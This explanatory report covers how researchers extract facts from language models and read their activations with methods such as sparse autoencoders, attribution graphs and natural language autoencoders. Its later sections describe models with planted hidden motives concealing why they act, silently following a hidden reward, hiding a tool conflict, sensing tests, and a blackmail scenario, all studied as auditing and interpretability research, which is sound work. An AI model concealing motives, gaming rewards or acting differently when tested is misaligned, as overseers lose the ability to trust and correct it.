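A crawl could go on forever if the model keeps producing new made-up names. The first two large crawls did not finish on their own, so Giordano and Razniewski (2025) tested the method on three narrow topics in *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*: ancient Babylon, the sitcom *The Big Bang Theory* and the DAX 40, a German stock index. They ran each crawl ten times with GPT-4.1-mini, and all thirty runs ended, typically within two or three hours.

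Repeated runs were similar in size but not in wording. To compare two runs, the researchers divided the number of names found in both by the number found in either. If one run gives "Hammurabi", "Marduk Temple" and "Nebuchadnezzar" and the other gives "Hammurabi" and "Temple of Marduk", the score is only 1/4, although both runs include Hammurabi and the same temple. The average score for Babylon was 0.33. When names with similar meanings also counted as matches, 58 percent of names had a match in the other run. Well-known subjects recurred more reliably than obscure ones.

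Changing the seed made almost no difference. Crawls that began from ten different Babylonian subjects, including a king, a festival and a language, resembled one another as much as ten crawls from the same seed. Raising the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its words, also had little effect.

Language mattered much more. The Italian, German and French crawls were still running after 96 hours, mostly because they kept producing slight variants of names already found. The Turkish crawl ended with 412 entities, while the Italian one had 11,759 when the researchers stopped it. But language alone does not explain the failures, because when Giordano and colleagues later ran the Babylon crawl in German and Italian with Llama 3.3 70B, it ended within three hours.

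The choice of model also mattered. Of five other models tested on Babylon in English, gpt-oss-120b and Llama 3.3 70B finished, but Llama 4 Scout, DeepSeek-R1 and Teuken 7B did not. Teuken got stuck adding the syllable "mu" to a royal name, and each longer version counted as a new entity. Even models that work properly cover different subjects. In the encyclopedia project, only 7.3 percent of subjects appeared in all three models' collections.

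Keeping only what several runs agree on makes the results more consistent. When Giordano and Razniewski compared the names common to three runs with those common to three others, the share with a match rose from 58 to 75 percent. The study did not test accuracy, however, and a model can repeat the same mistake in every run.

### What the model leaves out

GPTKB can only establish a minimum for what a model knows, because the model may leave out facts it could have given. Giordano and Razniewski measured how much 20 models left out when given the GPTKB prompt by comparing their answers on 500 subjects with facts from Wikipedia and other websites. Gemini 3 Flash covered the most, at 34.9 percent of those facts. GPT-5 Nano was the most accurate, with 92.8 percent of its statements supported, but it covered only 8.9 percent of the facts.

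The models surely never learned some of the missing facts. But with the same weights, Claude Opus 4.6 covered 17.2 percent at low reasoning effort and 30.6 percent at high effort. It returned nothing for 90 of the 500 subjects at low effort and for only 15 at high effort. Accuracy fell from 85.3 percent at low effort to 76.9 percent at high effort, so some of the additional statements were wrong.

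Wording also affects how many facts a model states. GPT-5.4 covered 11.7 percent of the facts when it had to use a fixed list of predicates and 21 to 27 percent when it could choose its own. Even a prompt that drew out everything a model will state would miss some of what it knows. *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (2024) reports that the correct answer is often among a model's most probable tokens even when the model replies "unsure". The Volvo bus question is a similar case.

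Only distinct, true triples count towards what a model knows. The total number of triples is not a minimum for how much it knows, because false statements and duplicates inflate it.

### Beliefs and facts

Philosophers usually hold that people can know only what is true. On that view, much of GPTKB is not knowledge, and Hu and colleagues say they would be equally happy to call it a "belief base". *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) formalises definitions of knowledge for language models, and Hu and colleagues place GPTKB's contents under one of the least demanding.

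The first version's entry for Bush gave him three children, but he had two, and version 1.5 names them as John and Richard. The wrong number was still a correct record of what GPT-4o-mini stated, so it was useful for studying the model, though not for learning about Bush. GPTKB Studio keeps false statements for the same reason. In one of its databases, OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna puts the two wings of San Francisco's Transamerica Pyramid near the base, when they are at the top.

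Ghosh and colleagues examined 50 triples from version 1.5 that they could not confirm. In 32 of them, the subject was real but the object was wrong, though often closely related. For example, the database lists William McKinley as the current representative of Ohio's 7th congressional district.

Even "belief" may be too strong a word for some entries. Anyone who believes that Ann is married to Bob also believes that Bob is married to Ann, but only 16 percent of the marriages in version 1.5 appear in both directions. Ghosh and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 directly about 100 of the missing reverse entries. It named the right spouse in 9 percent of cases, gave no answer in 13 percent, and invented an answer in the rest. It is safer to read a triple as the model's answer to a question about one particular subject. This fits Elhelo and colleagues' finding, from studying the inside of models, that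 the ability to recall a fact can depend on the form of the question.

### Open answers from closed models

All three large databases come from closed OpenAI models. The method only needs to send a model text and read its replies, so a company does not have to cooperate beyond selling access. The method can also test some of what a company discloses. For example, the number of deaths that version 1.5 records for 2024 drops sharply from June, which matches the date OpenAI gives for the end of GPT-4.1's training data.

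Simon Razniewski of TU Dresden co-wrote every version of GPTKB, the reproducibility study and the accuracy benchmark, so most of the evidence comes from the people who built the method. Outsiders can at least check it, because the databases and code are public and anyone can give the same model the same prompt until the company withdraws the model.

GPTKB 2.0 also shows visitors the steps by which the researchers' software produced a statement. For Bush's birth date, these include GPT-5-mini classifying "1890-03-11" as a plain value. The steps don't show how GPT-5.1 got from Bush's name to the date, though visitors could mistake them for an explanation of the model. Finding that out would take methods that read activations, and only OpenAI can use those on GPT-5.1.

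## How is a model's internal computation turned into something a person can read?

To learn how a model gets from "Colosseum" to "Rome", researchers have to turn its activations, which are thousands of unlabelled numbers, into something readable. Their methods differ mainly in how much interpretation they leave to the reader. The simplest returns a grid of single words, while a method that Anthropic published in May 2026 returns paragraphs of English.

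### The logit lens

A language model normally converts only its last activation into scores for the next token. The logit lens, which dates from 2020, applies the same conversion to an activation from an earlier layer:

ordinary prediction: scores = U × activation at the last layer

logit lens: scores = U × activation at layer 20

U is a table of weights already in the model, so the method requires no extra training. The full calculation also rescales the activation first. The method tends to work because each layer adds to the list it receives instead of starting a new one, so a half-finished list is often in roughly the form that the output step uses.

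The result is a grid with a row for each token of the prompt, a column for each layer and the highest-scoring tokens in each cell. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues with a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, the cell for "Tower" at layer 20 has "France" first and "Paris" third. The top tokens are often unrelated words in early layers, but they converge on the answer in later ones.

Anyone can read the words, but interpreting them takes some training. A token that ranks first at layer 10 may be gone by layer 15, and information the model relies on may never rank high enough to appear. The lens also fails on some models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that it gave nothing interpretable before layer 21 on GPT-Neo-2.7B, an open-weight model. To address this, the paper proposes the tuned lens, which adds a small translator for each layer,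 trained to convert that layer's activations into the form the output step needs.

### Activation patching

The logit lens can reveal that "Paris" is present in an activation, but not whether the model uses it. Activation patching tests this by copying an activation from one run of the model into another. It needs two prompts that differ only in the thing under study, and three runs:

| Run | Prompt | What the researcher does | Answer |
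|---|---|---|---|
| Source | The Eiffel Tower is in the city of | Saves the activations | Paris |
| Target | The Colosseum is in the city of | Nothing | Rome |
| Patched | The Colosseum is in the city of | Overwrites one activation with the saved one from "Tower", layer 20 | Paris |

This one activation was enough to change the model's answer from Rome to Paris. The lens's output needs careful reading, though, because the lens ranked "France" first for the activation that produced "Paris".

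Often a patch only shifts the probabilities, so researchers need a way to measure partial success. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, recommend taking the score for "Paris" minus the score for "Rome" in each run and then computing:

effect = (patched − target) / (source − target)

An effect of 0 means the patch did nothing, and an effect of 1 means it fully restored the Eiffel Tower answer. If the difference in scores is +6 in the source run, −6 in the target run and +3 after patching, the effect is 9/12, or 0.75. Researchers repeat this for every layer and position and plot the results as a curve or heat map, which shows where the relevant information is but doesn't describe what it is.

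The result can depend on several choices the experimenter makes, including the direction of copying. As *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains, copying from the Eiffel Tower run into the Colosseum run finds what restores an answer, while copying the other way finds what breaks it. The two need not agree. Hochman and colleagues found a second working route to most of the facts they tested, so breaking the route a model normally uses might leave its answer intact.

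Researchers also have to choose what to compare the source prompt with. Instead of using a prompt about the Colosseum, some add random noise to the tokens for "Eiffel Tower". Earlier work that used noise on GPT-2 XL suggested that factual recall is concentrated in the early and middle layers, with a clear peak around layer 16. When Zhang and Nanda swapped in a different subject instead, using 145 pairs of prompts, the peak largely disappeared. Across their settings, it was two to five times higher with noise. They suspect that noise pushes the model into states it never enters in normal use, and they recommend swapping subjects, which requires two names with the same number of tokens. Anyone who claims that a model stores its facts at a particular layer should therefore report the method used to locate them.

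### Sparse autoencoders

Neither method identifies the concepts that an activation represents. This is hard to do because a model seems to represent more concepts than an activation has numbers, so the concepts overlap and each number helps represent many of them. Researchers call this superposition. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network meant to separate the concepts.

It works on a large collection of activations from one layer. An encoder turns each activation into a much longer list of strengths, one per "feature", nearly all of them zero. A decoder then tries to rebuild the activation from the few that remain. Every feature has a direction, which is a list of numbers as long as the activation, and the decoder multiplies each direction by its strength and adds up the results:

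x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here x̂ is the rebuilt activation, b is a constant, f is a feature's strength and d is its direction. Training adjusts all of these to make the following quantity as small as possible, on average over many activations x:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + f₃‖d₃‖ + …)

The squared distance penalises rebuilding the activation poorly. The sum in brackets penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between the two. Without the second penalty, the network could spread every activation over all its features and separate nothing.

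Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied this method to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. Their largest autoencoder had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 on average were active on a given token. The rebuilt activations captured at least 65 percent of the variance in the originals. In a sample of ten million tokens, 65 percent of the largest autoencoder's features never became active, compared with 2 percent in the version with one million features.

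One feature responded most strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and more weakly to similar bridges and other monuments. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder had learned only from text. Another feature responded to transport infrastructure, including trains, ferries, tunnels and wormholes.

Training produces features without names like "Golden Gate Bridge", so somebody has to name each one by reading the passages in which it is most active and working out what they have in common. People can't do this for millions of features, so *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) presents an open-source pipeline that uses language models instead. In the version used by *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, GPT-4o-mini receives passages with the triggering words marked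 and writes a label. A second model receives the label and 14 unmarked passages, ten of them random and four chosen because the feature responds to them, and predicts which ones activate the feature. The label's score is the accuracy of those predictions.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that a label can score well on this kind of test even if it describes only something correlated with what the feature does. For example, the label "Golden Gate Bridge" might score well for a feature that represents San Francisco landmarks in general if the test passages mentioned no other landmark. Paulo and colleagues avoid part of this problem by also changing a feature's strength and scoring the label against the effect on the model's output.

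A sparse autoencoder gives the reader a list of labels with strengths. To use the list well, readers need to check the labels against example passages and remember that the list omits part of the activation. There is also some doubt about how much further the method will develop. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, which released sparse autoencoders for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, says the team has deprioritised fundamental research on such tools.

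### Attribution graphs

A list of features for one layer doesn't show how they combine to produce an answer. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed attribution graphs to show this in *Circuit Tracing*, and Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used them on Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. The second paper examined the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin", to find out whether the model worked out "Texas" as an intermediate step.

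They first trained a stand-in for part of the model. It imitates the feed-forward steps with features much like those of a sparse autoencoder, 30 million of them in this case, and leaves the attention steps as they are. For each prompt, the software measures the stand-in's remaining errors and adds them back, so that its output matches the original exactly. It then calculates how much each active feature contributes to each later one:

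contribution = strength of the earlier feature × weight of the connection

The result is a graph in which most nodes are features and the arrows show contributions. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. The software prunes the graph to about a tenth of its nodes, and the pruned graph explains about 20 percent less of the behaviour. People then read the features, label them and group similar ones by hand.

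In the finished diagram for the Dallas prompt, "Dallas" features lead to "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to produce "Austin". Another path runs straight from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model seems both to reason in two steps and to associate the two cities directly.

The explanation so far describes the stand-in, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it on the real model. They suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "Sacramento". They had settled on their labels before the test, and the explanation would have failed if the model had answered something else. Šekrst and Geld treat this as the best available standard for explaining a model's internals, but note that the features still belong to the stand-in.

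The same procedure showed that a model can plan a rhyme before it starts writing the line. Given "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the model finished the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, and changing them there changed the rhyme. Lindsey and colleagues found such planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

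Attribution graphs take the most work to read of all the methods here. Even after pruning, a graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows. Because the method holds attention fixed, a graph can show that information moved from "Dallas" to the end of the prompt but not why the model moved it. In a test on prompts that excluded the easy cases, the best stand-in for a small model, run without the error correction, predicted the same next token as the original only half the time. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from that quarter. Researchers outside Anthropic can draw graphs for some small open-weight models with the software from the company's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), which says the graphs "(partially)" reveal a model's steps.

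### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder is like a sparse autoencoder, but it represents an activation as a passage of English instead of a set of feature strengths. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues built them for three Claude models in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). Each uses three copies of the same language model. The first, the target, stays unchanged and supplies the activations. The second, the verbalizer, turns an activation into text, and the third, the reconstructor, turns the text back into an activation.

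The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt containing an instruction to describe a vector and a placeholder where the vector should go. The model normally looks up a list of numbers for each token. An activation is a list of the same length, so the software can scale it and insert it in place of the placeholder's list. The verbalizer then writes four or five short passages, one token at a time, in at most about 500 tokens.

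The reconstructor reads only those passages. It keeps the layers of the model up to the one under study and drops the rest. The software takes its activation at the last token, multiplies it by a learned matrix and adds a learned constant, and the result is the reconstructor's guess at the original activation. Training tries to minimise the average squared distance between the two:

L = E‖h − AR(z)‖²

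Here h is the original activation, z is the text that the verbalizer wrote about it, AR(z) is the reconstruction, and E is the average over many activations and texts. Since the size of L means little on its own, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues convert it into the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation. A system that ignored the text and always guessed the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. A score of 0.7 means the squared error is 30 percent of what it would be if the system always guessed the average.

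#### Warm start

Two fresh copies of the model cannot start this training immediately, because the verbalizer has never been given a later layer's activation in place of a word and responds with nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trained both copies on summaries first. They cut off passages of text at random points, recorded the target's activation at the last token, and had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise the text so far. The verbalizer learned to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the summary. One passage, about arrests at the Korean court in 1519, stopped at "the Annals of the Jos", and Claude's summary noted, among other things, that the unfinished word had to be the name of the Joseon dynasty. After this stage the FVE was typically 0.3 to 0.4.

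Claude Opus 4.5 was told to go beyond summarising and give the four or five features that a language model would use to predict the next words, focusing on what it "must be 'thinking about'". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that this prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and inevitably introduces unknown biases. When a finished autoencoder's output reads like a train of thought, that form comes in good part from Claude Opus 4.5's idea of what another model's thoughts would look like.

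#### Reinforcement learning

The main training improves the descriptions by trial and error. In the version for open-weight models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and the reconstructor turns each one back into numbers. The reward for each description is minus its squared reconstruction error, and training makes the wording of the better descriptions more probable. Trial and error is necessary because the verbalizer affects the loss only through the words it picks, and a word cannot change by a small amount the way a weight can. The reconstructor learns at the same time, by ordinary regression, to predict the original activations from the descriptions.

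Another penalty, called Kullback–Leibler, grows as the verbalizer's choice of words drifts from what it was after the warm start. The FVE for the three Claude models ended between 0.6 and 0.8, and each doubling of the number of training steps raised it by about the same amount. For Google's open-weight Gemma 3 27B, the FVE rose from 0.38 to 0.71 in a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors.

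### Why the text need not be readable or true

The loss compares one list of numbers with another. It doesn't measure whether a person can understand the text, or whether the text describes what the target model was processing. If the verbalizer wrote "purple purple fork" for every activation related to Texas, and the reconstructor learned to turn that phrase into a Texas activation, the loss would be as low as if the text had been about Texas.

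In early experiments without the warm start, some runs drifted into garbled text while the FVE went up. The warm start and the penalty on drifting keep the text in English, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think enough further training would probably produce a private code anyway. They tested for such a code by rewording the explanations, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly each time, so the reconstructor was mostly relying on the ordinary meaning of the words. The writing did get steadily worse during training, which is unsurprising because nothing rewarded good writing.

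A verbalizer could also score well by repeating the target's input word for word, because the copy would give the reconstructor a lot of information. The 500-token limit rules out a full copy of a longer text, but some explanations quote sentences from the input.

A readable explanation of an activation may still be false. Šekrst and Geld argue that a good reconstruction shows only that the explanation contains enough information to identify the activation. In an old example from the philosophy of language, a host who points out "the man with the martini" can direct a guest to the right person even if his glass contains water. An explanation with a mistake can likewise lead the reconstructor to the right activation and still be rewarded. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept the general point and report that explanations often contain confabulations, such as quotations that appear nowhere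 in the input. They reply that the explanations became more informative during training on tests with known answers, and that independent methods supported their main findings. This is the right kind of evidence, and it has to be gathered case by case.

### From rabbit to mouse

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues revisited the carrot couplet with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. At the line break after "grab it", the verbalizer's text repeatedly mentioned a rabbit and suggested that the poem would end with one. The text also contained many invented details, including a line about wearing a white jacket.

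To find out whether the rabbit mattered, they edited the text. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and left the rest alone. The reconstructor converted both the original and the edited text into activations, and subtracting one from the other gave a direction Δ that stood for the edit. They then added this direction to the model's real activation at the line break and let it finish the poem:

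new activation = h + α‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖

The number α sets the size of the push relative to the activation. When α was 0.5 or higher, "rabbit" disappeared from the endings, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common, in about equal numbers. One version was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

The method succeeded only about half the time, and some endings were incoherent, as in "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation instead of pushing it had no effect in Claude Opus 4.6. In the older Claude 3.5 Haiku, the same replacement consistently produced "mouse" when the autoencoder worked at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the planning. Each autoencoder reads only one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the model, so it may have only partial access to a plan that matters most at another layer.

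The mouse result may have a simpler explanation. The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the push may just have made the model more likely to write that word, whether or not it was planning ahead. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and offer a second experiment. A hidden instruction told Claude Opus 4.6 that it would earn a reward for even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. The model nearly always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the verbalizer's text and pushed the activations in the resulting direction, odd answers became much more common. A push in a random direction had less effect.

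No particular number appeared in that edit, so the objection about "mouse" doesn't apply. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the text captured a belief the model held before it chose a number. Šekrst and Geld prefer a weaker reading, in which the push works much like a prompt saying that even numbers are penalised. They accept that the activation influences the answer, but think it might encode the instructions or a leaning towards certain outputs instead of a belief. We cannot tell from the experiment which reading is right. The result is also fragile, since small changes to the prompt alter the model's behaviour and the effect does not seem to appear through Anthropic's public interface.

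### The Russian replies

The most convincing case involved early training versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered in Russian, Arabic or another language when the prompt was entirely in English. In one of these conversations, the model answered in Russian after the user mentioned vodka, but that word wasn't needed to trigger the switch. The verbalizer's text had been mentioning Russian since well before the word appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne".

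They then counted the names of languages in the explanations for five conversations that each switched to a different language. The language of the reply came up persistently long before the reply began. Mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero, so the verbalizer was not naming languages at random.

The explanations suggested that the model treated the user as a native Russian speaker. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues guessed that somebody had translated foreign prompts into English for the training data but left the replies in the original language, so the model learned to detect the "true" language behind an English question. They searched the data and found examples of such pairs.

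The case is persuasive because the existence of the faulty data could be checked, whatever anyone thinks about machine beliefs. The verbalizer's text suggested that the data existed, and a search of Anthropic's training data confirmed it. An outsider with the same explanations but no access to the training data could not have confirmed the guess.

The same investigation used two of the methods together in another case. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and rigged its calculator tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The verbalizer's text indicated that the model was relying on an answer it had worked out beforehand, and an attribution graph then showed a feature for numbers ending in 91 outcompeting one for numbers ending in 92.

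### How much expertise is left?

*Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's announcement for general readers, contrasts the method with earlier tools whose outputs trained researchers have to interpret. It says the new method "does speak for itself—literally". That fairly describes the output, which anyone who reads English can follow, but Anthropic's researchers do more than read it. They look for recurring themes, give more weight to claims that come up at several neighbouring tokens, and try to confirm a finding by other methods before they fully trust it. A newcomer reading a single explanation would not know to do this.

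The verbalizer is also limited by how much computation it needs. It writes hundreds of tokens for every activation it reads, so running it on every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens is impractical, and someone has to choose which tokens to examine.

Other researchers have found new uses for the verbalizer. In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Lin and Chanin (2026) gave one the directions from a sparse autoencoder instead of activations and got passable labels for some features. They write that they have no idea why this sometimes works. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used models given extra training to conceal a secret word, as in the party game Taboo. They subtracted the original model's activations from the altered model's and had the verbalizer describe the difference. The descriptions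 revealed the secret word for most of the models.

### Activation oracles and the Jacobian lens

A natural language autoencoder describes a model's activations without being given a question, while an activation oracle lets a researcher ask one, such as which language a passage is written in or whether the model suspects it is being tested. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes the oracle as a lightly retrained copy of the model that answers questions about activations placed in its prompt. Researchers train it on questions whose answers they already know. For example, they might give the original model a hidden instruction, save its activations and train the oracle to say what the instruction was.

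An oracle suits an investigator who knows what to look for. In the Russian case, nobody would have thought to ask whether the model represented an English speaker as Russian, and the question would have suggested an answer to the oracle. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained some oracles for comparison and found that rewording a question shifted the oracles' scores by around 10 percent in either direction. The training recipe was minimal and used a single set of questions, so better-trained oracles may be less sensitive to wording.

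The Jacobian lens goes back to lists of words. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Anthropic in July. It corrects a weakness of the logit lens, which treats an activation from the middle of the model as if it were already in the form used at the end. The new lens first estimates how a small change to an activation h at layer ℓ affects the final activations, both at the same position and at all later ones, and averages this over a thousand prompts:

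Jℓ = E[∂h_final / ∂hℓ]

scores = U × Jℓ × hℓ

As with the logit lens, U is the model's output table, and the formula leaves out a rescaling step. The result is a ranked list of words that the activation tends, on average, to make the model use now or later. When Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it only counted to five. As it counted, the lens returned "halfway" and "done", which appear in neither the prompt nor the reply, as well as "thoughts" and "consciousness".

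No second model writes these lists, so none can add invented details, but the reader has to work out what a few separate words mean together. The standard version also misses any concept that takes more than one token. It works only in part of the model, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, puts the most informative range in Claude Sonnet 4.5 at roughly 38 to 92 percent of the way through. It also may not suit every model. In *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, the older logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested in the small version of GPT-2 and at 22 of 23 in the medium one. GPT-2 is a tiny model from 2019, so the result may not carry over to Claude, but outsiders could run the test themselves.

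## How far can these explanations be trusted?

An explanation of a model's internals can be false, or it can be true but leave out something important. It can also concern an idea that people have no words for. A reader who has the model's input can catch some false statements, but nobody can spot an omission from the explanation alone.

### Invented details

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied confabulation by running the verbalizer for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary documents. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, picked out the claims that could be checked against each document and judged whether they were true. For a passage on Korean historical records, the verbalizer got the general subject right but reported a mention of the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a source the passage doesn't name.

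Claims about themes were true more often than claims about specific details, and most false claims had some connection to the document. When the researchers ran the verbalizer on each of a document's last ten tokens, claims that appeared at several of them were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any single claim was true. The researchers call the overall rate of false claims substantial and report that it stayed roughly flat during training.

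Researchers outside Anthropic have since measured the problem. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested the four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open-weight models. A judge model split each explanation into single claims and checked each against the text the target model had read. In a separate test, a judge saw only the explanation and had to pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates.

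| Target model | Claims without support | Share of the explanation they take up | Correct continuation picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 74.8% | 98.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83.1% | 67.5% | 96.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.3% | 55.4% | 98.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76.4% | 56.9% | 99.0% |

So at least three quarters of the claims had no support, yet the explanations still carried enough information to identify the right continuation nearly every time. For example, one source text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation correctly conveyed that the sentence was about somebody's real name, but gave the names "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". An unsupported claim can still be true, since a verbalizer may correctly guess something the text leaves out. These models are also much smaller than Claude Opus 4.6, whose rate of unsupported claims may be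 lower.

Lek and colleagues trained three more autoencoders and found that unsupported claims and bad writing increased as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate of false claims stayed flat on Claude. The two teams used different models and judges, so their results do not necessarily conflict. But neither result gives reason to expect that more training of the same kind will solve the problem.

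Rewarding accuracy directly helps. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) added a judge that rewarded true claims about the text and penalised false ones during the last 50 rounds of training, and accuracy rose substantially. When they used the judge from the start, the verbalizer learned to avoid false statements by being vague and hedging.

### Why claims about reasoning are harder to check

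Anyone with the text of the carrot couplet can see that it never mentions a white jacket, so Anthropic describes errors of this kind as easy to catch.

Suppose instead that the verbalizer reports that a model is planning to mislead whoever grades its work. No document records the model's plans, and the only direct evidence of them is the activation, which nobody could read in the first place. A verbalizer that invents quotations may well invent motives too, and Bazzani and Mossing's accuracy training cannot correct invented motives, because the judge can only mark claims it can check.

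Researchers can test these explanations indirectly. They can plant a motive in a model and see whether the method detects it, change the model's situation and see whether the explanations change as expected, or use the explanations to predict what the model will do next.

### The auditing game

Anthropic had already trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden motive. It first trained the model on synthetic documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models (the programs that score a model's replies during training). Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal why. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then had an AI auditor, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, look for the motive behind the odd behaviour.

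Anthropic reports that the auditor succeeded in 12 to 15 percent of attempts when it had a natural language autoencoder but no access to the training data. Without the autoencoder, it succeeded in under 3 percent, even with other interpretability tools. The autoencoder helped, but the auditor still failed about six times in seven.

Some features of the game helped the method. The verbalizer began as a copy of the doctored model, so its weights already contained the invented study. It may sometimes have recalled the study instead of reading it from an activation, and Lek and colleagues cite evidence that explanations can reflect what the verbalizer knows. The researchers also placed the autoencoder at a layer where earlier work had located the relevant feature. At a later layer, the explanations mentioned particular quirks but not the motive. When the auditor could search the documents from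 the first stage of training, it often found the invented study almost immediately, and the autoencoder added nothing.

The secret words that Blasi Núñez and colleagues recovered are a comparable success from outside Anthropic, again with something that researchers had planted.

### Does the model suspect a test?

Companies test models in invented situations, and a model that recognises the test may behave better than it otherwise would. Anthropic looked for signs of such recognition in Claude Opus 4.6. In a test of whether the model would take destructive actions while coding, such as deleting important files, the explanations indicated awareness of a test 16 percent of the time, although the model never mentioned any suspicion. The figure was 26 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming problems, and under 1 percent in real conversations on Claude.ai.

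The gap between tests and real use is more informative than the percentages. For each transcript, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took explanations at 50 random tokens of the model's replies and counted the transcript as showing test awareness if any explanation mentioned a test, so sampling 100 tokens would have produced higher figures. They acknowledge that the rule is arbitrary and advise using the results only for comparison.

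They also tested whether the measure changed when they tried to change the model's suspicion that it was being tested. Pushing the activations towards "this is a test" raised the measure, and pushing them away lowered it. Making the prompts more realistic also tended to lower it. In one case, they turned a formal chemistry question into a casual message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab.

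Šekrst and Geld accept that something inside the model distinguishes tests from real use but deny that these checks show it to be a belief. A state that only registered artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would have changed in the same way. Some of the evidence supports them. An excerpt from one explanation counted as aware on SWE-bench reads "Consistent with swebench task format", which by itself describes recognising a familiar kind of problem, something a model could do without considering whether it is being watched.

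A low score does not rule out that a model knows it is being tested, either. In a test where Claude had the chance to blackmail an engineer, the measure detected this awareness less often than Claude stated it outright. The measure sampled only 50 tokens from replies thousands of tokens long, but even tokens right beside the written suspicion showed no sign of it.

### Predicting what a model will do

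An explanation of why a model did something ought to help predict what would have made it act differently. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built a large test on this idea in *Would this change your answer?* In one case, they showed Gemma 3 27B a short piece of code that picks a random number using inputs named "max" and "min". Given 10 and 2, the code returns a number from 2 to 11, but Gemma usually stated the range as 2 to 9. Renaming the inputs "a" and "b" cut the error from 26 of 30 replies to 1, so the original names had caused most of the errors.

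An AI predictor read a conversation with a model and estimated whether a proposed change to the prompt would alter the model's behaviour. Sometimes it could also consult a natural language autoencoder, a sparse autoencoder or an activation oracle, but none of these tools helped. On 1,294 questions about Gemma, they changed the predictor's score by between −0.012 and +0.004, depending on the tool and settings, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Predictors from OpenAI and Google did no better with the tools.

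This is the most damaging result so far, and it comes from researchers who had good reason to hope for a different one. Karvonen led the work on activation oracles, and the other three authors helped create natural language autoencoders.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest a reason for the contrast with the auditing game. A planted secret stands out because it appears nowhere in the conversation. In ordinary behaviour the cause is usually something in the prompt, and the explanations mention both the cause and the behaviour without connecting them. Among the prompt changes that did alter behaviour, the autoencoder's text stated the causal link in only 0.6 percent of cases. The test is also limited, because the predictor could reason from the whole conversation. A tool might still help with questions that changing the prompt cannot settle, such as whether a model suspects it is being tested but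 does not say so.

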